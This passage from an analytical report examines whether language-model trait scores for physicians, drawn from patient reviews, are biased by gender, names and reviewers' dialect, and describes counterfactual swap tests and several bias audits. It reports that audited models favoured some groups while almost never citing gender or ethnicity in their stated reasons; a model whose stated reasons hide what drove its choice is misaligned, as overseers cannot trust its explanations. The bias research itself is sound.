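men: 0.298 × 0.74 + 0.702 × 0.63 = 0.663

women: 0.071 × 0.74 + 0.929 × 0.63 = 0.638

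Women score 0.025 lower than men on average, although no woman scores lower than a man in the same field. With a standard deviation of about 0.35, this gap is a Cohen's d of 0.07. That would be two-fifths of the gap Luo and colleagues found for competence, and more than the whole gap they found for agreeableness or extraversion. On those two traits, women might therefore score higher than men in the same specialty.

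Star ratings on Healthgrades show the same effect in real data. Female primary care doctors averaged 3.94 stars and male ones 4.01, while female surgeons averaged 4.38 and male surgeons 4.37. Across all reviews, women averaged 4.01 and men 4.24, a gap of 0.23, which is wider than in either group. Most of that gap arises because surgeons received 63% of the reviews of men but only 15% of the reviews of women. The effect on the trait scores should be weaker, since Luo and colleagues count each physician once, whatever the number of reviews.

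Luo and colleagues' requirement of at least five reviews per doctor may strengthen it again. On Healthgrades, male surgeons averaged 5.1 written reviews, female surgeons 3.2, and primary care doctors of either gender less than 1.4. The study pooled reviews from four sites, so more doctors could reach the minimum, but the rule probably still favors surgeons, especially male surgeons.

The full calculation involves many more specialties, and some of them would shift the result in the other direction. Pediatricians score above average on extraversion and sensitivity to patient satisfaction, and about half of the pediatricians in the data of Barnett and colleagues were women. Age differences may also hide part of a gap between men and women. In the Healthgrades sample, the men were about six years older than the women, and on Zocdoc the doctors who looked oldest received lower ratings. (Sehgal's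 software estimated an average age of 31, which is implausibly low for these doctors, but it may still have ordered them by age roughly correctly.) If older doctors get worse reviews, a comparison that ignores age makes women look better relative to men than they would at the same age.

Specialty is unlikely to explain the whole gap between men and women, since the Alabama gap remained after adjustment. Barnett and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis by Thawani and colleagues in which women received lower ratings even after accounting for specialty. Luo and colleagues have each physician's specialty, so comparing men and women within specialties would show how much of the gap remains.

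### Do they treat patients equally well?

The evidence on quality of care gives little reason to think men deserve higher scores. Madanay and colleagues cite research in which female doctors were more patient-centered than male doctors. Saifee and colleagues looked for studies showing that men provide better care and found no significant evidence that they do. In the sanctions data, medical boards had disciplined 1.7% of the men and 0.64% of the women. Sanctions are too rare, and probably too dependent on specialty, to measure ordinary care, but these rates don't suggest that men provide better care.

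If women treat patients better than men do on average, even equal scores would suggest that patients underrate women, and a gap in men's favor would understate the bias.

However, good care can have side effects that patients dislike. Barnett and colleagues cite research showing that female doctors have longer appointments, in which they ask more questions and give more information. Longer appointments could make the next patient wait. In the RateMDs reviews of internists, "wait" and "punctual" were among the words most typical of female doctors' reviews, and women's average punctuality rating was 0.09 stars lower than men's. A patient who complains truthfully about a forty-minute wait isn't prejudiced, but the complaint may still lower the conscientiousness score a model gives the doctor.

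Dunivin and colleagues found that 67% of negative reviews of women mentioned aspects of the practice such as staff, costs or waiting times, compared with 56% of negative reviews of men. They suggest that patients may blame women more for problems at the front desk, or that women may work in clinics with less capable staff. Reviews alone can't show which explanation is right, because they give only the patient's view of the clinic.

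An experiment can separate bias from real differences in conduct by keeping conduct the same. The clearest examples come from teaching. Barnett and colleagues describe a study in which students gave an anonymous teaching assistant lower ratings under a woman's name than under a man's. Saifee and colleagues mention a study by Rivera and Tilcsik in which switching from a 10-point to a 6-point scale reduced the gender gap in ratings. A new scale doesn't change how anyone teaches, so at least part of the original gap must have come from how people rated. These results make bias among patients more plausible, but students and patients judge different things, and the experiments don't show how much of the gap between groups of doctors is due to bias.

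### Who writes the reviews?

Even if patients as a whole judged male and female doctors equally, those who post reviews might not. On Google, women wrote about 60% more reviews than men. Men's reviews were somewhat more likely to be negative (an odds ratio of 1.15), and female doctors got a larger share of their reviews from women. The mix of reviewers should therefore have helped female doctors slightly, so it doesn't explain their lower ratings.

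A more serious possibility is that dissatisfied patients are more likely to post a review when the doctor is a woman. The contrast between Zocdoc and the open sites fits this idea. When a site invites every patient to write, contented patients who would otherwise have stayed silent may offset the complaints. But Zocdoc also removes reviews that contain profanity or claims about whether a diagnosis was accurate, and its patients are disproportionately urban. Sehgal also looked only at primary care, where the Healthgrades gap was 0.07 stars, which would be hard to detect among 1,455 doctors. To isolate the effect of who chooses to post, researchers would need to survey a random sample of the same doctors' patients and compare their opinions with the posted reviews.

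Reviews can also hide prejudice because patients choose their doctors. In Chan's experiment, some patients would have traveled more than 100 miles to see a white doctor instead of a Black one. People with such strong preferences will often avoid Black doctors and so never review them. The patients who do see Black doctors may view them more favorably than the public does, so the reviews would show less bias than those doctors face in the market.

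### Does the wider competence gap point to prejudice?

The wider gap for competence could reflect prejudice against women's expertise, or a difference in specialties between men and women. Radiologists and surgeons score especially high on perceived competence, so having more of them would raise a group's average on that trait more than on, for example, agreeableness.

Patients' own ratings also offer little support for the idea that distrust of women's expertise is the main cause. If it were, the gap should be widest for knowledge. Patients on RateMDs rate helpfulness, knowledge, punctuality and staff separately. Among doctors without sanctions, women were rated lower than men by 0.05 stars for helpfulness, 0.07 for knowledge, and 0.09 for both punctuality and staff. In Alabama, after adjustment for specialty, the gap was widest for knowledge, but only slightly, at 0.20 stars compared with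 0.19 for helpfulness and 0.17 for punctuality. Each of these figures has a standard error of nearly 0.07, so their order could easily be due to chance.

In the text of the Healthgrades reviews, the gender gap is larger in criticism of doctors' manner than in criticism of their competence. This is compatible with the tiny gap in agreeableness. Female surgeons received extra praise for their manner and female primary care doctors extra criticism, so an average over both groups could be close to zero and hide distinct biases among patients of different specialties.

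Prejudice among patients remains a plausible cause of part of the gap. But the wider gap for competence is weak evidence of prejudice, because patients' direct ratings don't clearly show the same pattern. The model was given each doctor's name with the reviews, so some of the extra gap may have come from its grading.

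## How the name and gender of the reviewed person affect the score

A model can add to the gap between male and female doctors by responding to a name or pronoun. An invented review reads, "Saw Dr. Hale on Tuesday. Brisk, but I got what I needed." The model could interpret "brisk" as efficient or cold. If its training data more often describe women doctors as warm and men as expert, it might score Susan Hale and Peter Hale differently on the same two sentences.

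### Where a name effect could come from

Language models learn which words tend to occur together by predicting words in very large collections of text. *Rewriting History* (2025) offers direct evidence that gender bias can arise this way. The researchers swapped the pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped professions. Models trained on the altered documents showed a smaller difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it.

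One way to picture the effect on a trait score is to treat the association as an expectation that the model holds before it reads the reviews:

score = (k × m + n × x) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of reviews, x is the average impression they give, m is the score the model would give a doctor from that group without any reviews, and k is the number of reviews that m counts for. Suppose m is 0.72 for men and 0.68 for women, and k is 5. The scores of a man and a woman then differ by 0.02 if they have the same five reviews, and by less than 0.004 if they have the same fifty. Real models may not follow this formula, but it shows why a name would probably matter most when the reviews are few or vague.

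The direction of the effect is harder to predict. A model that associates women with warmth might score a woman as warmer when the review is ambiguous, or it might score a brisk woman as colder than an equally brisk man because she is further from the stereotype.

Later training could also reverse the effect. After the first stage, developers train models to follow instructions and avoid discriminatory answers. If this training rewards favorable answers about women and minorities more reliably than even-handed ones, the model may favor the groups it would otherwise have marked down.

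### Running a counterfactual swap

A counterfactual swap can measure the effect of name or gender without reference scores. Young and Matthews (2026) provide a useful example from emergency medicine in *EQUITRIAGE*. They had five language models assign urgency levels to written descriptions of patients, presenting each patient once as a man and once as a woman.

The evaluator first chooses the texts. Young and Matthews drew 9,368 descriptions from real hospital records and balanced them by urgency and type of complaint. For trait scores, the best texts are reviews like those the system will grade, including many short and mixed ones.

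The next step is to change the name and the pronouns, both separately and together:

| Version | Name given to the model | Pronouns in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Peter Hale | he, him, his |
| Name only | Susan Hale | he, him, his |
| Pronouns only | Peter Hale | she, her |
| Both | Susan Hale | she, her |

The middle two versions show whether the name or the pronouns affect the score, but in both the name doesn't match the pronouns, which may itself affect the model. Using a neutral name such as Alex Hale and changing only the pronouns avoids this mismatch.

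Changing the reviewed person's gender in real text takes care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, gives instructions for swapping pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", and nouns such as "mother" and "father", while leaving everything else unchanged. In that study the patient is the person being assessed, but reviews also mention spouses, children and nurses, whose gender should stay the same. In one review that Luo and colleagues print, a mother praises the doctor who delivered her baby girl: "she was able to turn her head inside while I was delivering". "She" is the doctor and "her" is the baby, so a simple find-and-replace would change the baby's sex too.

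Changing a name to change the gender can also change the person's apparent race, so Young and Matthews picked each new name from a pool that matched the patient's recorded race. As a control, they replaced some names with others of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If scores change as much in the control as in the gender swap, gender may not be the cause.

Some texts make no sense after a gender swap. Young and Matthews excluded 22 descriptions from their comparisons, for reasons such as pregnancy or prostate trouble. An evaluator would also have to exclude a review in which a patient explains that she wanted a female doctor, and perhaps one of Luo and colleagues' examples, in which an angry patient calls a male psychiatrist "patriarchal". The evaluator can drop just the affected review from both versions and keep the doctor in the test, but the test then doesn't measure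 how the model handles such reviews, where gender may matter most.

Models can give different answers to identical text, so the evaluator has to run some texts twice. Young and Matthews ran 500 descriptions twice on Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and the urgency level changed in two of the 499 valid pairs (0.4%). When they swapped both name and gender, the level changed in 11.7% of pairs.

However, they ran the repeat test through a different online service from the main experiment. They also used this second service to test Gemini with only the gender changed, only the name changed, and both removed. The urgency level changed in 19.2%, 18.5% and 18.0% of cases, more often than when they changed both cues. Since the three rates are so similar, the change of service may account for much of them. Running every version through the same service at about the same time would prevent this problem.

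The evaluator subtracts the female version's score from the male version's for each doctor and averages the differences. A positive average means the scores favor men. The share of scores that change is a poor substitute for this average because it doesn't show which gender the changes favor. Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA model, changed its answer in 43.8% of Young and Matthews's pairs, but in nearly equal numbers in each direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in only 12.0% of pairs, but rated the female version less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. For chest pain, it rated the female version less urgent 91 times and the male version less urgent 10 times. An average over all texts can hide a strong effect in some of them, so a test on doctors should also report results by specialty and trait.

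To express the effect in standard deviations, the evaluator should divide it by the spread of ordinary scores, not the spread of the paired differences. If every woman lost exactly 0.001 points, the differences would have no spread, and dividing by it would make a trivial effect look infinite. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, calculated both measures and found that they can rank effects differently. They had models answer workplace surveys as employees described on profile cards. Changing the employee's gender moved the answers by 0.06 of a standard deviation in the human data, compared with 0.49 for changing the employee's role at work.

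Finally, if the average difference is close to zero, the evaluator needs an equivalence test to tell whether the effect is negligible or the experiment is too imprecise to show one. The evaluator sets a margin in advance, say 0.01 points, and runs two one-sided tests to rule out effects below −0.01 and above 0.01. At the usual 5% level, a model passes both tests if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. An estimate of 0.003 passes with an interval from −0.002 to 0.008 but fails with an interval from −0.015 to 0.021, though it doesn't differ significantly from zero in either case. If perceived clinical competence scores in the physician study have a standard deviation of roughly 0.35, a margin of 0.01 would be about a sixth of the gap between men and women in those scores.

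### The audit of physician recommendations

In their August 2026 audit, Gillani and Baig had seven models choose among five fictitious family doctors. They built 3,024 sets of five profiles and assigned each doctor's name, patient rating, fee and other details independently and at random, which separates the effect of the name from the effects of the other details. They also varied the format, wording and order, and collected 40,068 usable responses.

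A doctor with no advantage would be chosen 20% of the time. A female name raised this chance by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.2), about as much as cutting the fee by $12.50. Compared with white names, Hispanic names raised it by 2.8 points, South Asian names by 2.9 and Black names by 1.3. East Asian names made no clear difference. The models favored several of the groups that human decision-makers have tended to disadvantage, and Gillani and Baig suggest that training against bias had overcorrected. The preference for women ranged from almost nothing in Google's Gemma 3 to a clear effect in other models.

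Gillani and Baig also compared nine combinations of gender and ethnicity with white men, using an equivalence margin of 1.5 points. They could not establish equivalence for any of the nine. Hispanic, South Asian and Black women scored 5.7, 5.1 and 3.9 points higher than white men, with confidence intervals entirely above the margin, so the models clearly favored them. The results for the other six groups are inconclusive. Black men, for example, scored 0.5 points higher, but the interval, from −1.0 to 2.1, extends past the margin.

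Despite these preferences, gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons the models gave for their choices. Someone who checks the evidence that Luo and colleagues' model writes for each trait grade may likewise find no sign of prejudice, even if the name affected the grade.

Gillani and Baig used four first names and four surnames for each combination of gender and ethnicity, and they tested whether the choice among these names affected the scores. The audit failed this check, because the scores varied with the name by far more than chance would explain. Some names may be more familiar to the models, or may suggest something besides gender and ethnicity. The confidence intervals also don't include the uncertainty from choosing these particular names, so another set might give a noticeably different result.

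A small pilot tested four newer models from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The models chose doctors with female names 22% to 24% of the time and doctors with male names 16% to 19% of the time. They chose doctors with East Asian names most often, at 31% to 36%, compared with 12% to 19% for white names and 9% to 13% for Black names. But all four models saw the same 50 sets of profiles, so if the East Asian doctors in those sets happened to have better ratings or lower fees, every model would have seemed to favor East Asian names. Gillani and Baig ran the pilot inside a coding tool with different settings, and they treat it only as a source of questions for a full test.

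The audit measures which profile a model chooses, while trait scoring grades one person from reviews. A slight preference can decide which of two doctors who look equally good a model recommends, but it might be too weak to move a grade from Moderate to High. However, the profiles consisted of plain facts such as fees and years in practice. Reviews leave more to interpretation, so a name could have more influence on trait scores.

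### Evidence from hiring

Hiring researchers have long run correspondence experiments, in which they send employers applications that differ only in the candidate's name. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) applied this method to models that assessed applicants for teaching jobs in a large public school district, and found moderate differences by race and gender.

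Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes what appears to be the same project. The researchers changed names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts and had 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rate the candidates. Women and members of racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than white men, often by a few percentage points. The pattern remained when the researchers reworded the prompt, described the district as mostly white, or left out the transcripts. These researchers too suspect that the cause is overcorrection.

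Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, looked for this reversal across models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model decided whether to call back fictitious candidates for real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored men. Out of 48,048 pairs, it called back only the man in 1,750 and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points. Of the 12 later models tested for gender bias, ten favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. On race, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored white candidates by 2.12 points, while the later models either showed no clear gap or favored Black candidates.

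The timing fits the idea that training against bias caused the reversal, but only one model comes from the earlier period, and developers changed many other things between 2023 and 2026. Comparing the same model before and after such training would be a better test. The reversal may not be permanent, since GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

The other model without a clear gender gap was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Luo and colleagues used to score the 226,999 physicians. This is only slightly reassuring about their scores, because making a one-word decision on a résumé is very different from inferring agreeableness from a patient's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash, a later model in the same line, was affected by gender in the emergency descriptions. When the swap changed its answer, it rated the female version as less urgent 1.34 times as often as the male version.

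### When models give scores

In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) had five models score résumés from 1 to 5 and also rank them against one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked men well ahead of women, with average ranks of 1.11 and 1.89, where 1 is best. But when it scored résumés one at a time and only the names differed, women averaged slightly higher than men, at 4.27 and 4.21. The ranked résumés came from different people, so differences in quality may explain part of the contrast. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that the preference for women found in the physician audit would carry over to trait scores.

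The original résumés averaged 4.41, higher than either edited version, so editing seems to have lowered the scores more than gender did. An evaluator should therefore compare the male and female versions with each other, not with the original. The OpenAI results need more caution because Wen and colleagues print exactly the same male and female scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in all ten occupations, presumably a copying error.

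*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to trait scoring. Fourteen models rated how likable the people in six written profiles seemed, from 1 to 7. The researchers then swapped the names and pronouns, for example changing Dominic Reyes to Dominique Reyes. The average rating was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the swapped ones.

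This comparison could miss a gender bias because the original and swapped sets each had three men and three women. A model that rated every woman half a point higher would have given both sets the same average. Mahmud and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem, in which they described Alex Wilson as "he", "she" or "they". They found no significant effect, but they used only one profile. The profiles also described each person's character in some detail, so a model had less to infer than it would from a typical review.

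None of these experiments changed a name or pronoun inside a review and then graded the person again.

### The examples in the physician prompts

In the physician study, the model sees the doctor's name in the prompt and pronouns in many of the reviews. Models may respond to these two cues differently. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, studied the feedback that six models gave on 600 student essays. All six responded to gendered words inside the essays, and changing male words to female ones altered the feedback more than the reverse. Only the GPT and Llama models responded when the prompt stated the author's gender. They measured the wording of the feedback, not a score, and their list of swapped words included occupations, so some swaps may have changed more than gender. Still, a test that changed only the doctor's name could miss an effect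 of the pronouns.

Luo and colleagues' second prompt, on patient judgments, contains a further gender cue. Most of its sample remarks for high and low grades reveal the doctor's gender:

| Trait | Doctor in the high example | Doctor in the low example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal qualities and communication | Woman | Man |
| Perceived clinical competence | Woman | Man |
| Sensitivity to patient satisfaction | Man | Woman |
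| Sensitivity to clinical outcomes | Woman | Man |
| Social trust signals | Woman | Not stated |

Four of the five high examples use "she" or "her", and three of the four low examples that mention a gender use "he" or "him". For instance, the high example for competence begins "She diagnosed me quickly" and the low one "He misdiagnosed me". Models often imitate the examples in a prompt, so these could lead the model to give women higher scores. In that case, the men's lead would have been larger with neutral examples.

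The published results give no sign that the gender of the person in the examples strongly affects the scores. Men's largest leads are on competence, clinical outcomes and social trust, where the high example describes a woman. If the effect were strong, men should do relatively well on sensitivity to patient satisfaction, the only trait whose high example describes a man. The traits differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, and Luo and colleagues didn't measure one.

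An experiment could do so fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly sample the physicians and prepare a male and a female version of each physician's reviews, with names drawn at random from a long list. They would grade both versions with three prompts: the original, one with the genders in the examples reversed, and one that says "the doctor" throughout. They would use the same model and settings as the study.

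With the neutral prompt, the average difference between the male and female versions would show how the model responds to the doctor's name and pronouns. The other two prompts would show how their examples change that difference. If men led by 0.02 points with the neutral prompt, 0.01 with the original and 0.03 with the reversed one, the original examples would be shifting grades by 0.01 points in women's favor. Further versions that changed only the name or only the pronouns would separate their effects.

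The sample wouldn't have to be very large. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.15 and the true effect was zero, a 90% chance of showing equivalence within 0.01 points would require

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × (0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 2,400 physicians.

Two versions and three prompts would make fewer than 15,000 documents to grade. The researchers should also count how often the model gives a grade to one version and "No Evidence" to the other. If they dropped those pairs, they could miss an effect of gender on whether a doctor gets a grade at all.

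### What a swap leaves out

A name can suggest ethnicity, age, social class or an immigrant background as well as gender. Using many names reduces the influence of any one, but if the women's names sound younger than the men's, the average difference will still reflect age as well as gender. Changing only the pronouns avoids most of this problem. Pronouns don't indicate race, so tests for racial bias usually have to rely on names or explicit statements of race.

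Review sites are public, so a model may have seen a real doctor's ratings during training. If one version of a review keeps the doctor's real name and the other uses an invented name of a different gender, a difference in score could come from those ratings as well as from gender. It is safer to use invented names in both versions.

A swap also leaves the reviewer's gendered wording in place. The supervisors in Liu and colleagues' study mentioned families and children more often when they wrote about women. If a model associates such words with women, it may still treat a review as describing a woman after every "she" has become "he", and the swap will understate the model's response to gender. A model that scores such words wrongly can also pass the swap test and still underrate women, as in the earlier example of "lovely" and "brilliant".

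A model can also fail the swap test but look fair when researchers compare groups. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the strongest bias against women in Young and Matthews's swaps. Yet at each urgency level it assigned, the shares of women and men who were later admitted to hospital differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

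## How the reviewer's language and the amount of text affect the score

Changing a doctor's name or pronouns doesn't change the patients' writing, so the test can't show whether a model scores some patients' reviews less accurately than others. For example, "Doctor not make me hurry, all my question he answer" is warm praise from someone who is still learning English. If a model scores it as lukewarm, the doctor gets a lower score. This may affect doctors in immigrant neighborhoods more, because they may have many more reviews like this than doctors elsewhere in the same city.

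### From misread reviews to a gap between doctors

Suppose trained readers would give every review of two doctors, Dr. Silva and Dr. Hale, a score of 0.80 for agreeableness. The model agrees with them about reviews by native speakers, but it scores second-language reviews 0.10 too low. Second-language speakers wrote 16 of Dr. Silva's 20 reviews and 2 of Dr. Hale's 20. If every review counts equally, the model's scores are:

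Dr. Silva: 0.80 − 0.10 × 16/20 = 0.72

Dr. Hale: 0.80 − 0.10 × 2/20 = 0.79

Dr. Silva ends up 0.07 behind, although the patients of both doctors think equally well of them. Swapping the doctors' names would change nothing.

The extraction bias between two groups of doctors is the reading error multiplied by the difference in their shares of second-language reviews. If the reading error is 0.10 and such reviews make up 30% of the total for doctors who trained abroad and 10% for the rest, the bias is 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.02. Given the spread of agreeableness scores in the physician study, this is a Cohen's d of about 0.05, which is small but larger than the gap between men and women on that trait. The average effect on a group can be small even when a few doctors, like Dr. Silva, lose much more.

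Luo and colleagues grade all of a doctor's reviews as one document, so the reviews may not count equally. A model might give little weight to reviews it interprets poorly, and Dr. Silva's score would then depend mostly on four patients. Luo and colleagues also remove non-English text, so a patient who writes in Spanish has no influence on the score. Automatic language filters sometimes misclassify dialect as a foreign language, which could remove some English reviews too.

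Misreading reviews can raise a doctor's score as well as lower it. If many of a doctor's patients write in a second language and the model treats unclear reviews as neutral, it will score an excellent doctor too low and a bad doctor too high.

### Evidence from interviews, essays and mathematics answers

Most of the evidence on language comes from settings where people are scored on their own words. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded simulated job interviews with 100 Indian university students and 100 native English speakers in the UK and Ireland. They transcribed the recordings with software and replaced names, cities and institutions with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated the 194 usable transcripts on four qualities, each from 1 to 5.

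The table shows GPT-4o's median scores. The last column gives the UK lead in a regression that adjusted for vocabulary variety, sentence length, readability, and use of hedging and assertive words.

| Quality | Indian median | UK median | UK lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 | 0.28 |
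| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.83 |

Gemini also scored the Indian transcripts significantly lower on everything except self-promotion.

Rao and colleagues then put Indian names into 50 of the Indian transcripts, making eight versions of each to signal different combinations of gender, region and caste. Region and caste had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had a small effect on two of the four qualities, but it was no longer significant in a follow-up comparison. The test doesn't show how British names would have affected the scores, and someone who ran only this test might have concluded that the model treated candidates alike.

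The gap between the Indian and UK transcripts may not come from bias. No human readers scored them, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from differences in the answers themselves. The Indian participants were all aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents, although a manual check of 30% of the transcripts found mainly errors in names.

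Even if the gap is bias, it might not carry over to reviews. A model can score a candidate lower for telling a story badly without scoring a doctor lower because a patient told one badly. Removing names still left a large difference between the groups. This result is more relevant to reviews because it means that anonymizing them wouldn't guarantee equal treatment of the people who wrote them.

Unlike the interview study, *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) had human reference scores. It used 5,592 essays by US school students, 561 of whom weren't native English speakers. GPT-4o guessed each writer's language background in one session and scored the essay from 1 to 6 in another.

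When GPT-4o guessed the writer's background correctly, its average error, ignoring direction, was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrongly or gave no answer, its error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. Similarly, in a regression, a correct guess added 0.50 points more to the error for non-native writers than for native ones. Some of the baseline values in this regression are negative, so it probably uses signed errors, but it is unclear from the paper whether the non-native writers' scores were too high or too low.

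The study also doesn't show that recognizing a writer's background caused the errors. The essays that GPT-4o recognized probably had the most unusual grammar, which could have made them harder to score even if it hadn't recognized them. Its guesses were right about 82% of the time, but guessing that every writer was a native speaker would have been right about 90% of the time. For reviews, the main lesson is that the error for reviewers whose English differs most from the standard could be much larger than the average for all second-language reviewers.

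An essay score is partly a judgment of the writer's English. Mathematics answers are closer to reviews, because the grade should depend on what the student says, not the grammar. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues took 394 students' answers that contained features of African American English, such as double negatives. They made a copy of each answer with that feature changed to standard English and had GPT-4o score both versions from 0 to 4.

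The original answers scored 0.02 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.09. The small difference is reassuring but not conclusive, because the interval includes a loss of 0.13 points. That is about 0.15 standard deviations, nearly as large as the widest gaps between men and women in the physician study.

The two versions were also quite similar, since most copies kept other dialect features and misspellings. At least one edit reversed the meaning. A student wrote "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", which in this dialect means that nobody can pay more, but the edited copy meant that anyone could.

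When the researchers told GPT-4o not to penalize African American English, scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the copies. The instruction may not have caused the increase, because the new prompt also stopped requiring a complete explanation for full marks, and that change could have raised both sets of scores.

Models may do worse when they judge character. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias* found that models associated tweets in African American English with more negative traits than tweets in standard American English, and that this bias was stronger when the models were given both together.

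*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also reports that naming the dialect made the bias worse for some traits, so an instruction like the one in the mathematics study could increase bias. The traits in this paper are the writer's, so a doctor would be affected only if the model rated the doctor lower because it rated the reviewer low, or gave that reviewer's praise less weight. Joining reviews into one document places different people's writing side by side, so it is worth testing whether the model gives some reviewers' praise less weight.

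Part of the problem may come from how developers train models. During training, reward models score a language model's answers so that it learns what people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on white mainstream English.

### Tests on real reviews

The most direct evidence from reviews comes from small, older models. For *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), Srirag, Painter and colleagues collected Google reviews of places in four countries. They trained three models on each country's reviews to predict from the text whether the star rating was high or low, and measured accuracy with the F1 score (maximum 100).

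On one-star and five-star reviews, the models averaged 95.0 for Indian reviews and 93.5 for American ones. On two-star and four-star reviews, they averaged 75.6 for Indian reviews and 86.5 for American ones. The models thus had difficulty with moderate opinions, where a trait grade is also most open to interpretation.

Language may not explain the whole difference. Only 15% of the Indian reviews in the harder test had two stars, compared with 32% of the American ones, and this version of the F1 score tends to fall when one category is rare. Indian reviewers may also use the stars differently. But when the researchers left out the shortest quarter of reviews, the Indian score rose to 82.0 while the American score barely changed, so short reviews seem to be a large part of why the Indian score was low.

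To avoid relying on star ratings, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of Australian, Indian and British English label the reviews and Reddit comments in *BESSTIE*. They report in the dataset's documentation that models did worse on Indian English, which they attribute to dialect features and language mixing.

In contrast, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that the confidence of Jev, a model that labels text, matched its accuracy more closely on Indian English than it typically did on other tasks. The mismatch was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on the seven others. The other 21 models all had a mismatch of at least 0.181 on the Indian English task. The paper cautions that one test on one dialect can't certify fairness.

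The reviewer's gender could also affect the score. *RobBERT* (2020) introduced a Dutch language model that classified highly positive book reviews more accurately when women had written them. Dunivin and colleagues found that female doctors get a larger share of their reviews from women than male doctors do, so a similar error could create a gap between the two groups' scores.

Researchers have the data to test for differences by age. *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2023) used 100,000 reviews by people known to be under 35 or over 45 on Trustpilot, a consumer review site. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025) proposes using reviews written in similar contexts to compare how well language models handle Mainland and Taiwan Mandarin. Researchers could use the same approach to compare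 patients with different language backgrounds who reviewed similar doctors.

In none of these tests did a model grade a person described in a review. Researchers could test this by having editors rewrite reviews of a doctor from dialect or second-language English into standard English, then having the model grade the doctor from each version. People who know the dialect would need to check the rewrites, or mistakes like the one about the twelve dollars would distort the result.

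### When silence counts as a low score

Even if a model interprets every word correctly, reviewers may not mention a trait it has to score. For social trust signals, Luo and colleagues' prompt gives conflicting instructions about this case, so the model could return either a low grade or "No Evidence".

If the model chooses the low grade, doctors with fewer reviews get lower scores. In the Healthgrades data of Madanay and colleagues, those with fewer reviews include female surgeons. Suppose that one review in five recommends the surgeon, whether the surgeon is a man or a woman, and that a single recommendation earns a score of 1. The chance that n reviews contain no recommendation is 0.8<sup>n</sup>, if patients write independently:

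| Number of reviews | Chance of no recommendation | Average score if silence counts as 0 | Average score if silence gives no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (roughly the average for female surgeons) | 51% | 0.49 | 1 |
| 5 (roughly the average for male surgeons) | 33% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.89 | 1 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.99 | 1 |

Men score 0.18 higher than women when silence is counted as zero, although patients are equally likely to recommend either. Given the spread of social trust scores in the physician study, this gap would be a Cohen's d of about 0.5, more than three times the one Luo and colleagues found. Their minimum of five reviews makes the effect smaller, but a difference between 10 and 20 reviews would still produce a gap of about 0.10.

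The effect doesn't always favor men. Female primary care doctors had slightly more written reviews than male ones (an average of 1.36 versus 1.24), so they would gain a little. The effect also depends on how often patients mention a trait. About 63% of the Healthgrades reviews mention technical competence, so the chance that five reviews all leave it out is below 1%.

Luo and colleagues' model probably didn't often give a doctor a zero just because the reviews didn't mention a trait. Social trust signals had the highest average of the ten traits, at 0.761, which would be surprising if many doctors had received a zero because nobody recommended them. The printed examples of low grades also contain hostility, such as a demand that the doctor lose his license, while several complaints that don't mention reputation appear under "No Evidence". But the researchers chose these examples from the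 grades with the highest confidence, so the examples show little about how the model handled borderline cases.

### Leaving out doctors without a score

Giving no score avoids false zeros, but the average then covers only the doctors whom patients said enough about. Imagine 100 male and 100 female family doctors. Half of each group are warm and deserve 0.80 for agreeableness, and half are cool and deserve 0.40, so both groups should average 0.60. Patients always mention warmth. They also mention coolness in every cool woman, but in only half of the cool men, perhaps because they expect less warmth from men. The averages among doctors with a score are:

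women: (50 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.60

men: (50 × 0.80 + 25 × 0.40) / 75 = 0.67

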